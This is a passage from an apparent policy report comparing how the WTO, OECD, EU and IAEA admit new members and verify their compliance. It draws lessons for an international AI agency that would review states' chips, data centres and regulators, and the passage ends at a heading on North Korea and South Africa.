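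The reciprocity argument has some force. The founders cut their tariffs in eight rounds of negotiation after 1947, and WTO members now account for about 98 per cent of world trade. A newcomer gets the benefit of all those cuts on the day it joins, and the right to bring disputes. *WTO membership increased by 140 percent* (The Point, 2026) reports that the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, puts the resulting growth in trade at 140 per cent. A candidate that made no concessions would benefit from markets that others had opened despite some losses to their own producers.

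This explains why a newcomer should cut its tariffs, but not by how much. India, a founder, has tariff ceilings that average around 50 per cent, while China's average around 10 per cent. It also doesn't explain the translation duty, which does not compensate anyone for their tariff cuts. The safeguard and the anti-dumping method even withdrew part of the access that China was making concessions to get.

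Incumbents justified these clauses differently. In the WTO working party report, some members cited the size, rapid growth and transitional nature of China's economy as reasons to tailor its terms. The general anti-dumping rules are designed for economies where markets set prices, and in much of China markets did not. That is a good reason for a special rule while the problem lasts, and Section 15 let an industry avoid the special method by showing that it operated under market conditions.

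Some candidates see a benefit in strict terms. Ethiopia's trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, told the working party in November that membership would be a "legally binding anchor for our reforms, guarding against policy reversal". A reforming government can use WTO commitments to make its reforms harder for later governments to reverse, though those governments may not want to be bound.

### A working party for AI

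An AI agency could copy the WTO's questioning quite easily. A candidate would submit a memorandum on its chips, data centres, large training runs and AI laws, and members would look for gaps in it. Members that license chip exports would have some evidence of their own, since they know roughly what their companies have shipped to the candidate.

Electricity offers another check. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a data centre with a supply of 100 megawatts could run around

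100,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71,000 chips.

If the candidate had declared 20,000 chips at that site, the working party could ask what the remaining power was for. The answer might be innocent, such as a planned expansion. Members could also ask who rents the chips, since a foreign company could carry out a large training run in a country with no AI laboratory of its own.

Useful questions about the regulator cover practice as well as law: whether its staff can enter a data centre without the owner's consent, how many of them could tell a training run from ordinary use, and whether it has ever fined a company. WTO working parties spend much of their time on legal texts, but a new AI regulator might have a good statute and too few staff to enforce it.

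Bilateral bargaining would be harder to transfer to an AI agency. A candidate can extend a tariff cut to every member without harming its own security, but it might not be able to do the same with access to its data centres. A candidate that let American inspectors examine its chips might not want to give Chinese inspectors the same right. The agency could extend promises of conduct, such as advance notice of training runs, to all members and let its own inspectors keep the confidential details. It would also have to stop existing members from using the talks for commercial ends. Under a clause as open as Article XII, a member could demand that the candidate buy the member's cloud services or drop a tax on the member's technology companies.

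The WTO's slow pace would be a more serious problem for an AI agency. A state that applied in mid-2016 and took the average time would be joining about now, on the basis of a memorandum written before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. An agency could set deadlines for questions and require candidates to update their memorandum, but it would also need to keep numbers that soon become outdated out of the protocol. If a newcomer accepted a training limit of 10^24 FLOP in its own protocol and the agency later raised the general limit, a literal reading like the one in the raw-materials case could hold the newcomer to the old limit. The newcomer's terms should therefore refer to the general limit as amended and state whether the treaty's exceptions apply.

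It is also unclear what the agency could offer in return. Access to AI chips, the main reward in the MIRI draft, comes closest to market access. But WTO members must give a newcomer the tariff rates they have promised, whereas governments usually grant export licences for advanced chips at their discretion. To make chip access a comparable reward, supplier states would have to bind themselves to sell to any member in good standing. They may be unwilling to do this because they treat the technology as a matter of national security.

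Without such a promise, the agency could still share safety tests, incident warnings and time on publicly funded computers, which a small country might value highly. But China accepted the WTO's terms in 2001 because its exporters needed access to existing members' markets, and the United States needs nothing comparable from an AI agency.

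## How does the OECD examine a candidate?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, which compare their policies and agree on common standards. Membership does not bring tariff cuts. Committees of officials from member countries review a candidate's laws and practices field by field, and the candidate can join only when every committee is satisfied.

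### From the first decision to the invitation

The OECD's governing body is the Council, in which every member has a seat. The Council first decides whether to open talks, considering among other things whether the country is like-minded and a significant player. It then adopts a *roadmap* for that country alone. Indonesia's roadmap (OECD, 2024) followed about five weeks after the decision to open talks. It names the committees that will carry out the review and the principles each will apply, but the Council can change the terms during the process.

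The candidate next submits an *initial memorandum*, which compares its laws and practices with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. Romania has to address more than 270 such instruments, according to Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval*. Some are legally binding Decisions, but most are Recommendations, which are not binding, though members expect each other to follow them.

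The committees then work in parallel. Indonesia faces 26 committees, on subjects from tax and bribery to fisheries and shipbuilding. For each committee, OECD staff gather information and write a background report. The committee questions the candidate, sometimes over several rounds, and can also discuss the candidate in closed session. It considers whether the candidate is willing and able to apply the instruments in its field and how the candidate's policies compare with members' best practices. It also decides which laws and other reforms the candidate must adopt before the review ends. Once satisfied, the committee adopts a *formal opinion*.

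The Council receives all the opinions as one package, so a single unfinished review holds up the rest. The candidate submits a final statement accepting the duties of membership, and the Council decides unanimously whether to invite it to join. The country then ratifies an accession agreement and deposits its accession document with the French government. The candidate pays for the whole process in advance, including OECD staff time.

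### Accept, delay, reserve or reject

Under the OECD's (2015) roadmap for Costa Rica, the country could accept each instrument outright, accept it with a deadline for implementing it, accept it with a reservation or observation, or reject it. A reservation exempts the country from part of the text, while an observation records how the country applies it. Costa Rica used a reservation, for example, to keep its rule that all private cars on its roads need local insurance, whatever cover they already have.

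The OECD expected candidates to use rejections and reservations "as sparingly as possible" and warned that they could affect the Council's decision. A candidate that wanted more time had to explain why and supply a detailed action plan.

Costa Rica rejected no OECD instruments in the *Agreement on the Terms of Accession of the Republic of Costa Rica* (2020). It accepted 33 with deadlines between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, and attached reservations, observations or similar remarks to nine others. Twenty-five of the deadlines fell after it became a member in May 2021, so even a system that demands reform before entry can leave much of it until afterwards.

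Indonesia's roadmap no longer lists the four positions. It allows reservations only where they fit the practice of existing members, and it does not mention rejection. Those members have had more freedom, because under the OECD Convention a Recommendation does not apply to a member that abstained when the Council adopted it.

### Costa Rica's tax review

The Council opened talks with Costa Rica in April 2015 and invited it to join in May 2020, after 22 committees had reviewed the country. The tax committee's review is unusually easy to follow because the OECD (2020) published a summary at Costa Rica's request. The committee divided the review among eight subsidiary bodies, which relied on the memorandum of February 2016, a questionnaire and several missions to San José.

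The working party on tax treaties examined Costa Rica at one meeting and asked for nothing further. The working party on consumption taxes criticised Costa Rica's sales tax because it covered very few services and did not follow OECD principles on letting businesses recover the tax they pay on their inputs. A third body objected to the country's free-trade zones, where companies that exported services paid no tax for 8 to 12 years and half the normal rate for a further period. These companies could make no more than half of their sales in Costa Rica, so the tax break mainly served to attract business from other countries. Costa Rica promised to change the rules by the end of 2018.

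The tax committee finished its review on 10 April 2018, before either reform had become law. Costa Rica enacted the sales-tax reform that December and the free-zone law on 29 May 2019, five months after the promised date. The committee took a risk by relying on promises, but the Council was still waiting for other committees, so it could see both laws before it voted.

In a statement carried by Scoop, Ángel Gurría, then the OECD's Secretary-General, said that Costa Rica's legislature had passed over a dozen laws as a direct result of OECD recommendations. They included an overhaul of competition policy and a reform of the national statistics system. Costa Rica was also under pressure from the G20, whose finance ministers called in 2016 for criteria to identify countries that did not cooperate on tax transparency. Costa Rica risked being identified as one. It created a register of companies'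 real owners the following year, and it is hard to say how much of that reform was due to its OECD candidacy.

The investment committee gave Costa Rica the 17th of its 22 approvals in November 2019, according to CINDE's *Costa Rica gets approval of OECD Investment Committee* (2019). The committee that reviews members' economies gave the last approval shortly after a discussion on 19 March 2020, according to CIAT's *Costa Rica* (2020). It had been making recommendations on growth and public finances since 2016.

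### Colombia's last two committees

Colombia's candidacy, which began in 2013, shows how commercial bargaining can enter an expert review. Of the 23 committees that reviewed the country, those on labour and trade finished last. The labour committee approved Colombia on 22 March 2018 (Icso, 2018, *Colombian president says country 'already complies' with OECD standards*), which left only the trade committee, where the United States had concerns.

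USCIB's *Colombia Officially Joins OECD, Becomes 37th Member*, from an American business group, names medicines, spirits and trucks as the main sectors in dispute. Colombia had a programme that tied the sale of new trucks to the scrapping of old ones. Finance Colombia quotes an OECD judgement that the programme was a serious barrier to trade and a source of corruption. KEI (2018), a group that campaigns for access to medicines, published a list of business demands framed as "pre-accession" recommendations. One demand would have changed the membership of the panel that reviews new medicines.

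The trade committee completed its opinion shortly before the Council invited Colombia in May 2018, although some of these disputes remained open. Colombia had to accept a follow-up assessment at every meeting of the trade committee for two years after it joined, according to the OECD's *Colombia Post accession Report 2023* (2023). TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, complained that the process gave too little weight to workers' rights and the rule of law.

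Colombia made some reforms of general value, such as removing ministers from the boards of state-owned companies. But if a committee can withhold its opinion, a member with a commercial complaint has some of the leverage it would have in a WTO working party. Under Indonesia's roadmap, members should not let bilateral issues obstruct accession. This rule may not help much, because a complaint about one company's sales also falls under the trade committee's general principle on market access.

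### The candidates in late 2026

Eight countries are candidates. According to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, the Council took the first step in accession talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania in January 2022. Five received roadmaps that June, and Argentina got one in March 2024, after a change of government. The OECD opened talks with Indonesia and Thailand in 2024.

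Romania has advanced furthest. It had 18 of its 25 formal opinions in January 2026. By September, Romania's president was saying that it had met all the technical conditions and was waiting for a political decision (Gheorghe, *România a bifat toate condițiile tehnice pentru OCDE*, 2026). Its negotiator, Luca Niculescu, said in October that one "small detail" remained for a government with full powers to settle (AGERPRES, *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD*, 2026). He has since become prime minister, but Romania had still not joined in early November (ACTMedia, *PM Niculescu*, 2026).

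Niculescu described Romania as the first of the eight to complete the process in practical terms, so Argentina, Brazil, Croatia and Peru were still under review in October. Bulgaria's parliament had to pass a package of laws by the end of July for the country to have a chance of an invitation this year, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession*.

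Indonesia puts its own progress at 80 per cent and aims to join in 2028 (Almira, *RI Akan Jadi Negara ASEAN Pertama di OECD, Proses Aksesi Capai 80%*, 2026). That figure may be generous, since *Indonesia Advances OECD Accession to Boost National Competitiveness* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reports that officials are still preparing for a trade committee meeting in April 2027. Twenty-five committees are reviewing Thailand, and a Thai vice-minister expects his country to join by late 2028 (EconoTimes, *Thai Finance Vice-Minister Sees OECD Membership Within Two Years*, 2026).

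Russia was a candidate for almost 15 years. The Council opened talks with Russia, Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia in 2007, and the other four joined in 2010. The OECD suspended Russia's process in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and ended it after a Council meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

The eight countries that joined the OECD between 2010 and 2021 took an average of about four years from the opening of talks, compared with ten and a half at the WTO. Both averages cover only the candidates that got in. The OECD also chooses which countries may start, whereas the WTO accepts almost any application. Latvia and Lithuania, which had already adopted EU law, needed just over three years, while Costa Rica needed six and Colombia almost seven.

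### The OECD's own AI standard

The OECD's legal instruments have included a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence since 2019, which members of the Global Partnership on AI must also support. It calls for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and safe, with developers and users accountable for how it works. It does not limit training or require models to pass a test.

A candidate has to assess its laws against this Recommendation, as it does against the others. The Digital Policy Committee also considers whether Indonesia's policies encourage the development and responsible use of "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", alongside broadband, privacy and digital security. Costa Rica accepted the Recommendation without a deadline or a remark. This was a small step, because it had already endorsed the text voluntarily in 2019, as had Argentina, Brazil, Colombia,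 Peru and Romania.

No digital-policy review of a candidate's AI policy appears to be public. Accession talks are confidential by default, and any background report the OECD publishes during the process must leave out the final evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has ever made a candidate change its AI law.

### A committee system for AI

An AI agency could divide its examination in the same way. Chip specialists could check a candidate's compute declaration while other experts examined laboratory security, model testing and the powers of the national regulator. Each group would have to approve, so a candidate could not make up for a weak regulator with concessions elsewhere.

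The OECD also handles changing standards better than the WTO. Any instruments it adopts during a review also apply to the candidate, and a new member mostly takes on the same instruments as everyone else. An AI agency that worked this way could change its training limit for new and existing members at once.

Candidates may attend most OECD committee meetings but take no part in decisions. Attending teaches their officials how members work, and Niculescu calls the OECD the best school of governance in the world. An AI agency would need to be more careful about letting candidates attend, because its experts might discuss weaknesses in particular models or the security of particular data centres in front of a state that had not yet accepted any duties.

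The model's weakest point is its evidence. OECD committees rely largely on laws, statistics and what governments tell them. These sources work for a sales tax, because the statute is public and businesses notice how officials apply it. They would not reveal an undeclared data centre, so an AI agency would still need inspectors.

Peer pressure also depends on what candidates want. Thailand and Indonesia hope membership will raise their credibility, attract investment and lock in domestic reforms, according to CNA's *Southeast Asia's OECD hopefuls* (2026). The United States and China attract AI investment without such an endorsement. China is neither an OECD member nor a candidate, so the OECD's experience offers little guidance on how a rival AI power would respond to review by its competitors.

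The workload would also be heavy. About 25 committees review each of the eight current candidates, which requires some 200 formal opinions, and Indonesia's roadmap suggests that committees cap the number of reviews at each meeting. An AI agency with only five committees would need 750 opinions to admit 150 states. It could reserve the full examination for countries with large data centres and give the rest a short one, but a full examination can be slow. The OECD's tax committee alone took more than two years to review Costa Rica, and a laboratory can train several generations of models in that time.

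## How does the European Union make entry depend on adopting its law?

A country that joins the European Union must adopt the whole body of EU law, known as the *acquis*, and can negotiate only how and when it will apply particular parts. Much of the acquis is directly binding, and courts enforce it. The OECD, by contrast, lets joining countries attach reservations to some of its standards.

Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union allows any European state to apply if it respects and commits to promoting the EU's values, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The member governments decide on the application unanimously, after consulting the European Commission (the EU's executive) and obtaining the European Parliament's consent. They then conclude an accession treaty with the candidate, and every country involved must ratify it.

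Article 49 also requires members to take account of the conditions that their leaders have agreed. The leaders set the main ones at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, and the *Copenhagen criteria* have three parts:

- **Political:** stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities.
- **Economic:** a functioning market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU.
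- **Legal and administrative:** the ability to take on the duties of membership, which includes adopting the acquis and having the staff and institutions to apply it.

The leaders added that the EU must be able to absorb new members, so a country can meet all three criteria and still have to wait.

The European Commission reports on each candidate every year. In its 2013 report on Montenegro, it counted laws already in place and, as a rule, ignored drafts that parliament had not yet passed. This test was stricter than the one the OECD's tax committee applied to Costa Rica.

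### How the talks work

The Commission divides the acquis, the body of EU law, into 35 chapters, such as taxation, fisheries and public procurement. Candidates negotiate 33 of them, and the other two cover EU institutions and leftover matters. The process begins with a law-by-law comparison. Commission officials explain the EU's rules in a chapter at one meeting, and at a second the candidate explains how its own laws differ and how it plans to change them.

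The members then set *benchmarks*, which are tasks the candidate must complete to move on. An opening benchmark must be met before talks on a chapter start and may require only an action plan. Closing benchmarks usually require new laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The two chapters on courts, fundamental rights and policing also have interim benchmarks, because reforms in these fields take years and the EU wants to check their progress. Members must agree unanimously to each step.

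If a candidate cannot apply a rule by the day it joins, it can ask for a *transition period*, a fixed time after entry during which the rule does not fully apply. Poland, which joined in 2004, was allowed to restrict farmland purchases by other EU citizens for 12 years. Existing members can also ask for transition periods, and they kept the right to restrict workers from Poland and seven other new members for up to seven years.

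The Commission changed the method in 2020. It grouped the chapters into six clusters, and the EU now normally opens all the chapters in a cluster together. The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts, the fight against corruption and public procurement, opens first and closes last. A candidate cannot close any other chapter until it has met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law. If a candidate reverses its progress, the EU can suspend the talks, reopen chapters or cut funding. Bulgaria and Romania had joined in 2007 with judicial reforms unfinished, and the Commission wanted to settle such problems while it still had leverage.

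### One chapter from start to finish

Montenegro became a candidate in December 2010 and opened accession talks in June 2012, according to the European Commission's *Progress Report on Montenegro 2013* (2013). Chapter 10, on information society and media, covers telecommunications, online services and broadcasting. Commission officials explained the EU's rules in December 2012, and Montenegro presented its own in January 2013.

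The chapter opened on 31 March 2014. The Council of the EU's *Second meeting of the Accession Conference with Montenegro at Deputy level* (2014) gives the two closing benchmarks. Montenegro had to align its laws with EU rules on the independence of its telecoms regulator and on audiovisual media. It also had to show that it would have enough capacity to enforce all the chapter's rules by the time it joined.

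Montenegro took more than ten years to meet the two benchmarks. The Council of the EU's *European Union Common Position* (2024) describes the changes. The telecoms regulator no longer had to transfer its surplus revenue to the state budget, and a law of October 2024 gave it full control of its own budget and set procedures for appointing and dismissing its leaders. The broadcasting regulator gained the power to impose fines. The benchmarks concerned independence and capacity and did not name a directive, so they could still be used after the EU replaced its main telecoms law in 2018.

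Regulators were only one cause of the delay. Members confirmed only in June 2024 that Montenegro had met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law, and IEU Monitoring (2024) notes that the country had not closed a chapter in seven years. Montenegro closed Chapter 10 that December, along with the chapters on intellectual property and enterprise. But it had passed its new telecoms law only two months earlier, so it might not have been ready much sooner.

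When the chapter closed, the EU still asked Montenegro to continue aligning with eight EU laws adopted since 2022, including the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and rules on cybersecurity and media freedom. Montenegro accepted the chapter's acquis, or body of EU law, "as in force on 12 December 2024" and declared that it would be ready to apply it on accession. The EU noted that more law might follow and kept the right to return to the chapter.

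The document does not name the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024. The EU therefore closed the chapter nearest to AI without testing whether Montenegro could enforce an AI law. The Commission calls this chapter "Digital transformation and media" in its *Montenegro Report 2025* (2025). Montenegro will still have to apply the AI Act when it joins, unless it negotiates a transition period. It signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in November 2024, and its government has since started work on a first AI strategy for 2026–2030, according to Digital Watch's *Montenegro*.

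### When governments comply

*Governance by Conditionality* (2004), by the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, proposed the best-known explanation of why candidates accept all this. Under its *external-incentives model*, a government adopts EU rules if it thinks the reward outweighs the drawbacks at home. The conditions have to be clear, so that the government knows what will earn the reward. The reward's size, timing and credibility also matter. The drawbacks include political damage to the government and resistance from groups that can block reform.

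Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier stated the model in words. A simple version in symbols is that a government complies when

(p₁ − p₀) × d^t × R > C.

R is the value of membership, C is the burden of complying, t is the number of years until entry, and d, which is less than 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each year of waiting. The chance of admission is p₁ if the government complies and p₀ if it does not. The incentive to comply is weaker if the government doubts the promise of admission, which lowers p₁, or the threat of exclusion, which raises p₀.

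Suppose that membership is worth 100, compliance costs 30, the annual discount factor d is 0.9, and complying raises the chance of entry by 90 percentage points. If entry is five years away, the discounted reward is about 53, so the government complies. If entry is 15 years away, the reward is about 19, so the government refuses. The government would also refuse at five years if complying raised the chance of entry by only 40 points, because the reward would be about 24.

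Their comparison of central and eastern European countries fitted this account fairly well. In the early 1990s, governments there adopted EU rules unevenly. Once the EU had made membership a realistic prospect, conditional on adopting the acquis, candidates adopted rules in almost every field, including burdensome ones. Membership was so valuable that the burden of any single rule seldom determined whether a candidate adopted it.

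Political conditions worked less evenly, because meeting them could threaten a government's hold on power. In 1997 EU leaders left Slovakia out of the first group of countries to start membership talks, citing the conduct of Vladimír Mečiar's government. Mečiar did not change course. A coalition that wanted EU membership took office after the 1998 election and carried out the reforms, and Slovakia joined in 2004. By contrast, Latvia loosened its citizenship rules for Russian speakers in 1998, which was unpopular but did not endanger the government.

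Turkey's reforms slowed after its prospect of membership became doubtful. It had abolished the death penalty in peacetime in 2002 and passed many other reforms before its talks opened in 2005. French and German politicians then questioned whether Turkey should ever join, and in 2006 the EU froze eight chapters of the talks because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus. The talks have been at a standstill since 2018, and legal action against elected officials and opposition figures intensified over the past year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). The model can account for this, but Turkey's government also gained at home from its control over courts and critics, and might have turned away from the EU anyway.

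EU leaders promised the Western Balkans a future in the EU in 2003, but Croatia is the only country in the region to have joined since. Existing members have sometimes used their vetoes to hold up countries that had done what the EU asked. In *Reforming EU Enlargement Governance and Advancing a Principled Gradual Integration*, Manoli blames institutional friction, misuse of procedure and confusion about what "gradual integration" means. The study draws on 109 interviews and a survey of 9,011 people in nine candidate countries. When Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier returned to their model in 2020, they found that the EU's conditions had less effect in south-eastern Europe, where the prospect of membership was less credible.

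Montenegro is harder to explain this way. It amended its telecoms law in 2017 and 2019 and passed new media laws in 2020, years in which it closed almost no negotiating chapters and membership looked remote. These laws may have done the government little political harm at home, or it may have wanted them for its own reasons, a possibility Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call lesson-drawing. The model also has a measurement problem. Researchers often judge how much political harm a reform would do a government only after they know whether the government carried it out, and they can then explain any refusal by saying the harm would have been great.

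### Enlargement in late 2026

Montenegro is the candidate closest to entry. By 19 November it had provisionally closed 25 of its 33 negotiation chapters, nine of them since Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July (The Brussels Times, *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed*, 2026). It wants to close the other eight by the end of the year, which Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, calls realistic. A working party has been preparing the accession treaty since April (WeBalkans, *EU and Montenegro close accession negotiations on freedom of movement of workers*, 2026). Every member state must then ratify the treaty.

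Montenegro closed three chapters in its first 12 years of talks and has closed 22 since December 2024. Some of those 22 were nearly ready earlier, but the interim benchmarks had blocked them. The member states also became more willing to enlarge the EU after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The pace of accession therefore depends on what the members want as well as on what the candidate does.

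Albania has opened all its negotiating clusters, met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law and begun to close chapters. It aimed to finish its talks in 2027, and Ukraine and Moldova aimed to finish theirs in 2028 (Agerpres, *Europe's next chapter*, 2025).

By mid-October, Ukraine and Moldova had opened four clusters, containing 24 chapters (The New Union Post, *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage*, 2026). On 20 November, after Hungary withdrew its veto, the members' ambassadors agreed to open the last two clusters, one on the environment and transport and the other on agriculture and regional funds (Moldova Suverană, *Pas important pentru parcursul european al R. Moldova și Ucrainei*). A conference with each country still had to open them formally. The Commission's new roadmap puts Moldova ahead of Ukraine and gives Ukraine no date for joining, according to Zoria's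 *Brussels’ new roadmap puts Moldova ahead of Russia-attacked Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine's progress depends on court and anti-corruption reforms that its parliament must pass during a war.

Other candidates have stalled. In its November report, the Commission found no substantive progress in Serbia's talks and described Georgia as a candidate "in name only". As with Slovakia under Mečiar, the EU is asking these governments to accept limits on their own power.

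The Commission is also trying to give candidates some of the benefits of membership before they join. Under a plan of 6 October, they could enter parts of the EU's single market if they are ready in the field concerned. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes gradual integration for candidate countries* reports that access would be conditional and reversible and would not replace full membership. A month later, the Commission proposed a more predictable way of admitting candidates to EU programmes and agencies, according to The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration* (2026). Montenegro already takes part in the EU's digital funding programme and is an observer in the body of European telecoms regulators.

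The arithmetic above suggests why this could help. A government that was 15 years from entry refused a reward of 100 because it was worth only 19. If the EU delivered 33 of the 100 after two years and the rest after 15, the total would be worth about

0.9 × (0.9^2 × 33 + 0.9^15 × 67) ≈ 36,

which exceeds the cost of 30. But a government that already had much of the market access might lose interest in the remaining reforms, so the EU has to be willing to take the access away again.

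Under the October plan, future accession treaties could also allow the EU to suspend a new member's voting rights in the most serious cases of backsliding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). If existing members accept this, they may feel able to admit a country with less proof beforehand.

### A reward and a rulebook for AI

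The EU can ask a great deal of candidates because it offers access to a market of about 450 million people, large subsidies and a vote on future law. It also decides both whether a candidate has met the conditions and whether it receives these benefits. An AI agency that promised access to chips would decide only whether a state had met the conditions, unless the states that supply chips bound themselves to follow its findings. A state might pass the agency's review and still be refused chips, which lowers p₁, or fail the review and get them through a bilateral deal, which raises p₀. The incentive to comply would then be weak even for a government that badly wanted chips.

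The agency would also start without a rulebook. The EU wrote most of its acquis for its own members over several decades, and a candidate can read it before applying. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the EU's AI Act, which Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine will have to adopt anyway. An agency could borrow parts of it, but other governments might object to rules written by the EU, and the Act is still changing. In November 2025, little more than a year after it entered into force, the Commission proposed postponing some of the main duties it imposes.

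Bargaining chapter by chapter would be slow for rules that change often. If the agency revised its safety standards every four months, they would go through about 32 versions during a negotiation as long as the one on Montenegro's chapter 10. Even with a faster procedure, if a candidate's parliament needed nine months to pass each change, its law would be at least two versions out of date on the day it took effect.

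The EU's practice suggests a partial answer. An AI agency could fix a cut-off date for each chapter, judge the candidate on the rules in force that day, and require it to adopt any later rules before entry. It could also write benchmarks that test lasting abilities, as in chapter 10. A candidate might have to show, for example, that its regulator can obtain test results from a developer and stop a release. These powers would remain useful even after a particular safety test became obsolete.

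National statutes, like an accession protocol, could leave out the numbers that change fastest. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can amend that threshold without new legislation. A candidate state could likewise put the duty to report large training runs in its statute and let its regulator set the threshold by order, following the agency's current figure. The regulator could then update the threshold in weeks.

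Some parliaments would resist because a foreign body could change their companies' duties, and their country would have no vote on the changes while it was a candidate. EU candidates accept this because they expect to vote on EU law once they join. The MIRI draft would leave most members without a vote even after joining, so a rulebook that the Council could rewrite at any time would be much harder to accept.

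## Can inspection and declaration of computing power be made a condition of entry?

A state can join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without opening its whole nuclear industry to inspectors, though people who call for an "IAEA for AI" often assume otherwise. India, Israel and Pakistan are members, but the agency inspects only particular reactors, plants and materials there, under what Nuclear Engineering International calls item-specific safeguards. It cannot inspect their weapons programmes. Andorra has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material without being a member, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021).

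A new member of the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and the approval of the General Conference, under the agency's statute (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Neither body has to insist on full inspections. The duty to accept them comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

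### What a state owes after joining the NPT

Article III of the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires states that join later to start negotiating the agreement by the day they deposit their accession document and to have it in force within 18 months. But the treaty takes effect for them on the day of deposit, so a state can be a full party for a year and a half before any inspector has checked its stocks.

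Some states have taken much longer. In mid-2025 three parties still had no agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). One was Somalia, which had ratified the treaty in 1970. It brought an agreement into force in 2026 (European Union, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). Somalia has no nuclear industry, so the delay did little harm, but the treaty contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

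The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires a state to send an *initial report* on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency turns this report into an inventory and sends inspectors to check it. At this stage, they may go anywhere that the report or their own work indicates there is nuclear material. Later, routine inspections cover only agreed points in each plant, and for a reactor they may take up no more than a sixth of an inspector's working year. To look elsewhere, the agency can request a *special inspection*, which requires the state's agreement or, in urgent cases, a demand from the Board.

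Inspectors have to establish that the report is correct and complete. They can test correctness by weighing and sampling what the state has listed. Completeness is harder to confirm, because they are looking for unlisted items that may be somewhere they have no right to enter.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, checked the declared fuel and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on several ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

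The IAEA's Board responded by confirming that the agency should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved a model *Additional Protocol*, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and access. A state with a Protocol also declares its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and the factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

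The IAEA could not impose the Additional Protocol on states that already had safeguards agreements, because amending an agreement requires the state's consent. Amending the NPT would have required approval from a majority of its parties, including every nuclear power in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board. Even then, the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. The Protocol therefore became a separate agreement that each state could accept or decline. An AI agency that leaves strong inspection rights out of its founding text may face the same difficulty with its first members.

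By the end of June 2025, 144 states had a Protocol in force, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force. Brazil is the best-known state to refuse. It argues that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. It also has enrichment technology to protect and a nuclear submarine programme, and it already exchanges inspections with Argentina through a joint agency. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for the safeguards system, while South Africa wants every state to adopt the Protocol but accepts that it is voluntary. Egypt objects to accepting further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT.

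The argument continued at the NPT's review conference in May 2026. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post comparing the drafts, notes that the first one described an agreement and a Protocol together as the "enhanced verification standard" for states with both. Later drafts dropped this phrase and called the Protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision". The conference ended without an agreed text, largely because of a dispute over naming Iran.

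Supplier countries have tried to use trade conditions instead. The NPT forbids its parties to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless safeguards cover the material involved. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed to require safeguards on *all* the buyer's nuclear material. Its members could not agree to require the Protocol for all sales, and in 2011 they required it only for enrichment and reprocessing technology, with wording that let Brazil and Argentina rely on their joint inspections for the time being.

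Individual suppliers can ask for more, as Australia does by making the Protocol a condition of its uranium sales. But a supplier that wants the business may settle for less. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). The final terms may be stronger, because Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that Saudi Arabia was preparing to give the agency additional powers (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*).

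### North Korea and South Africa

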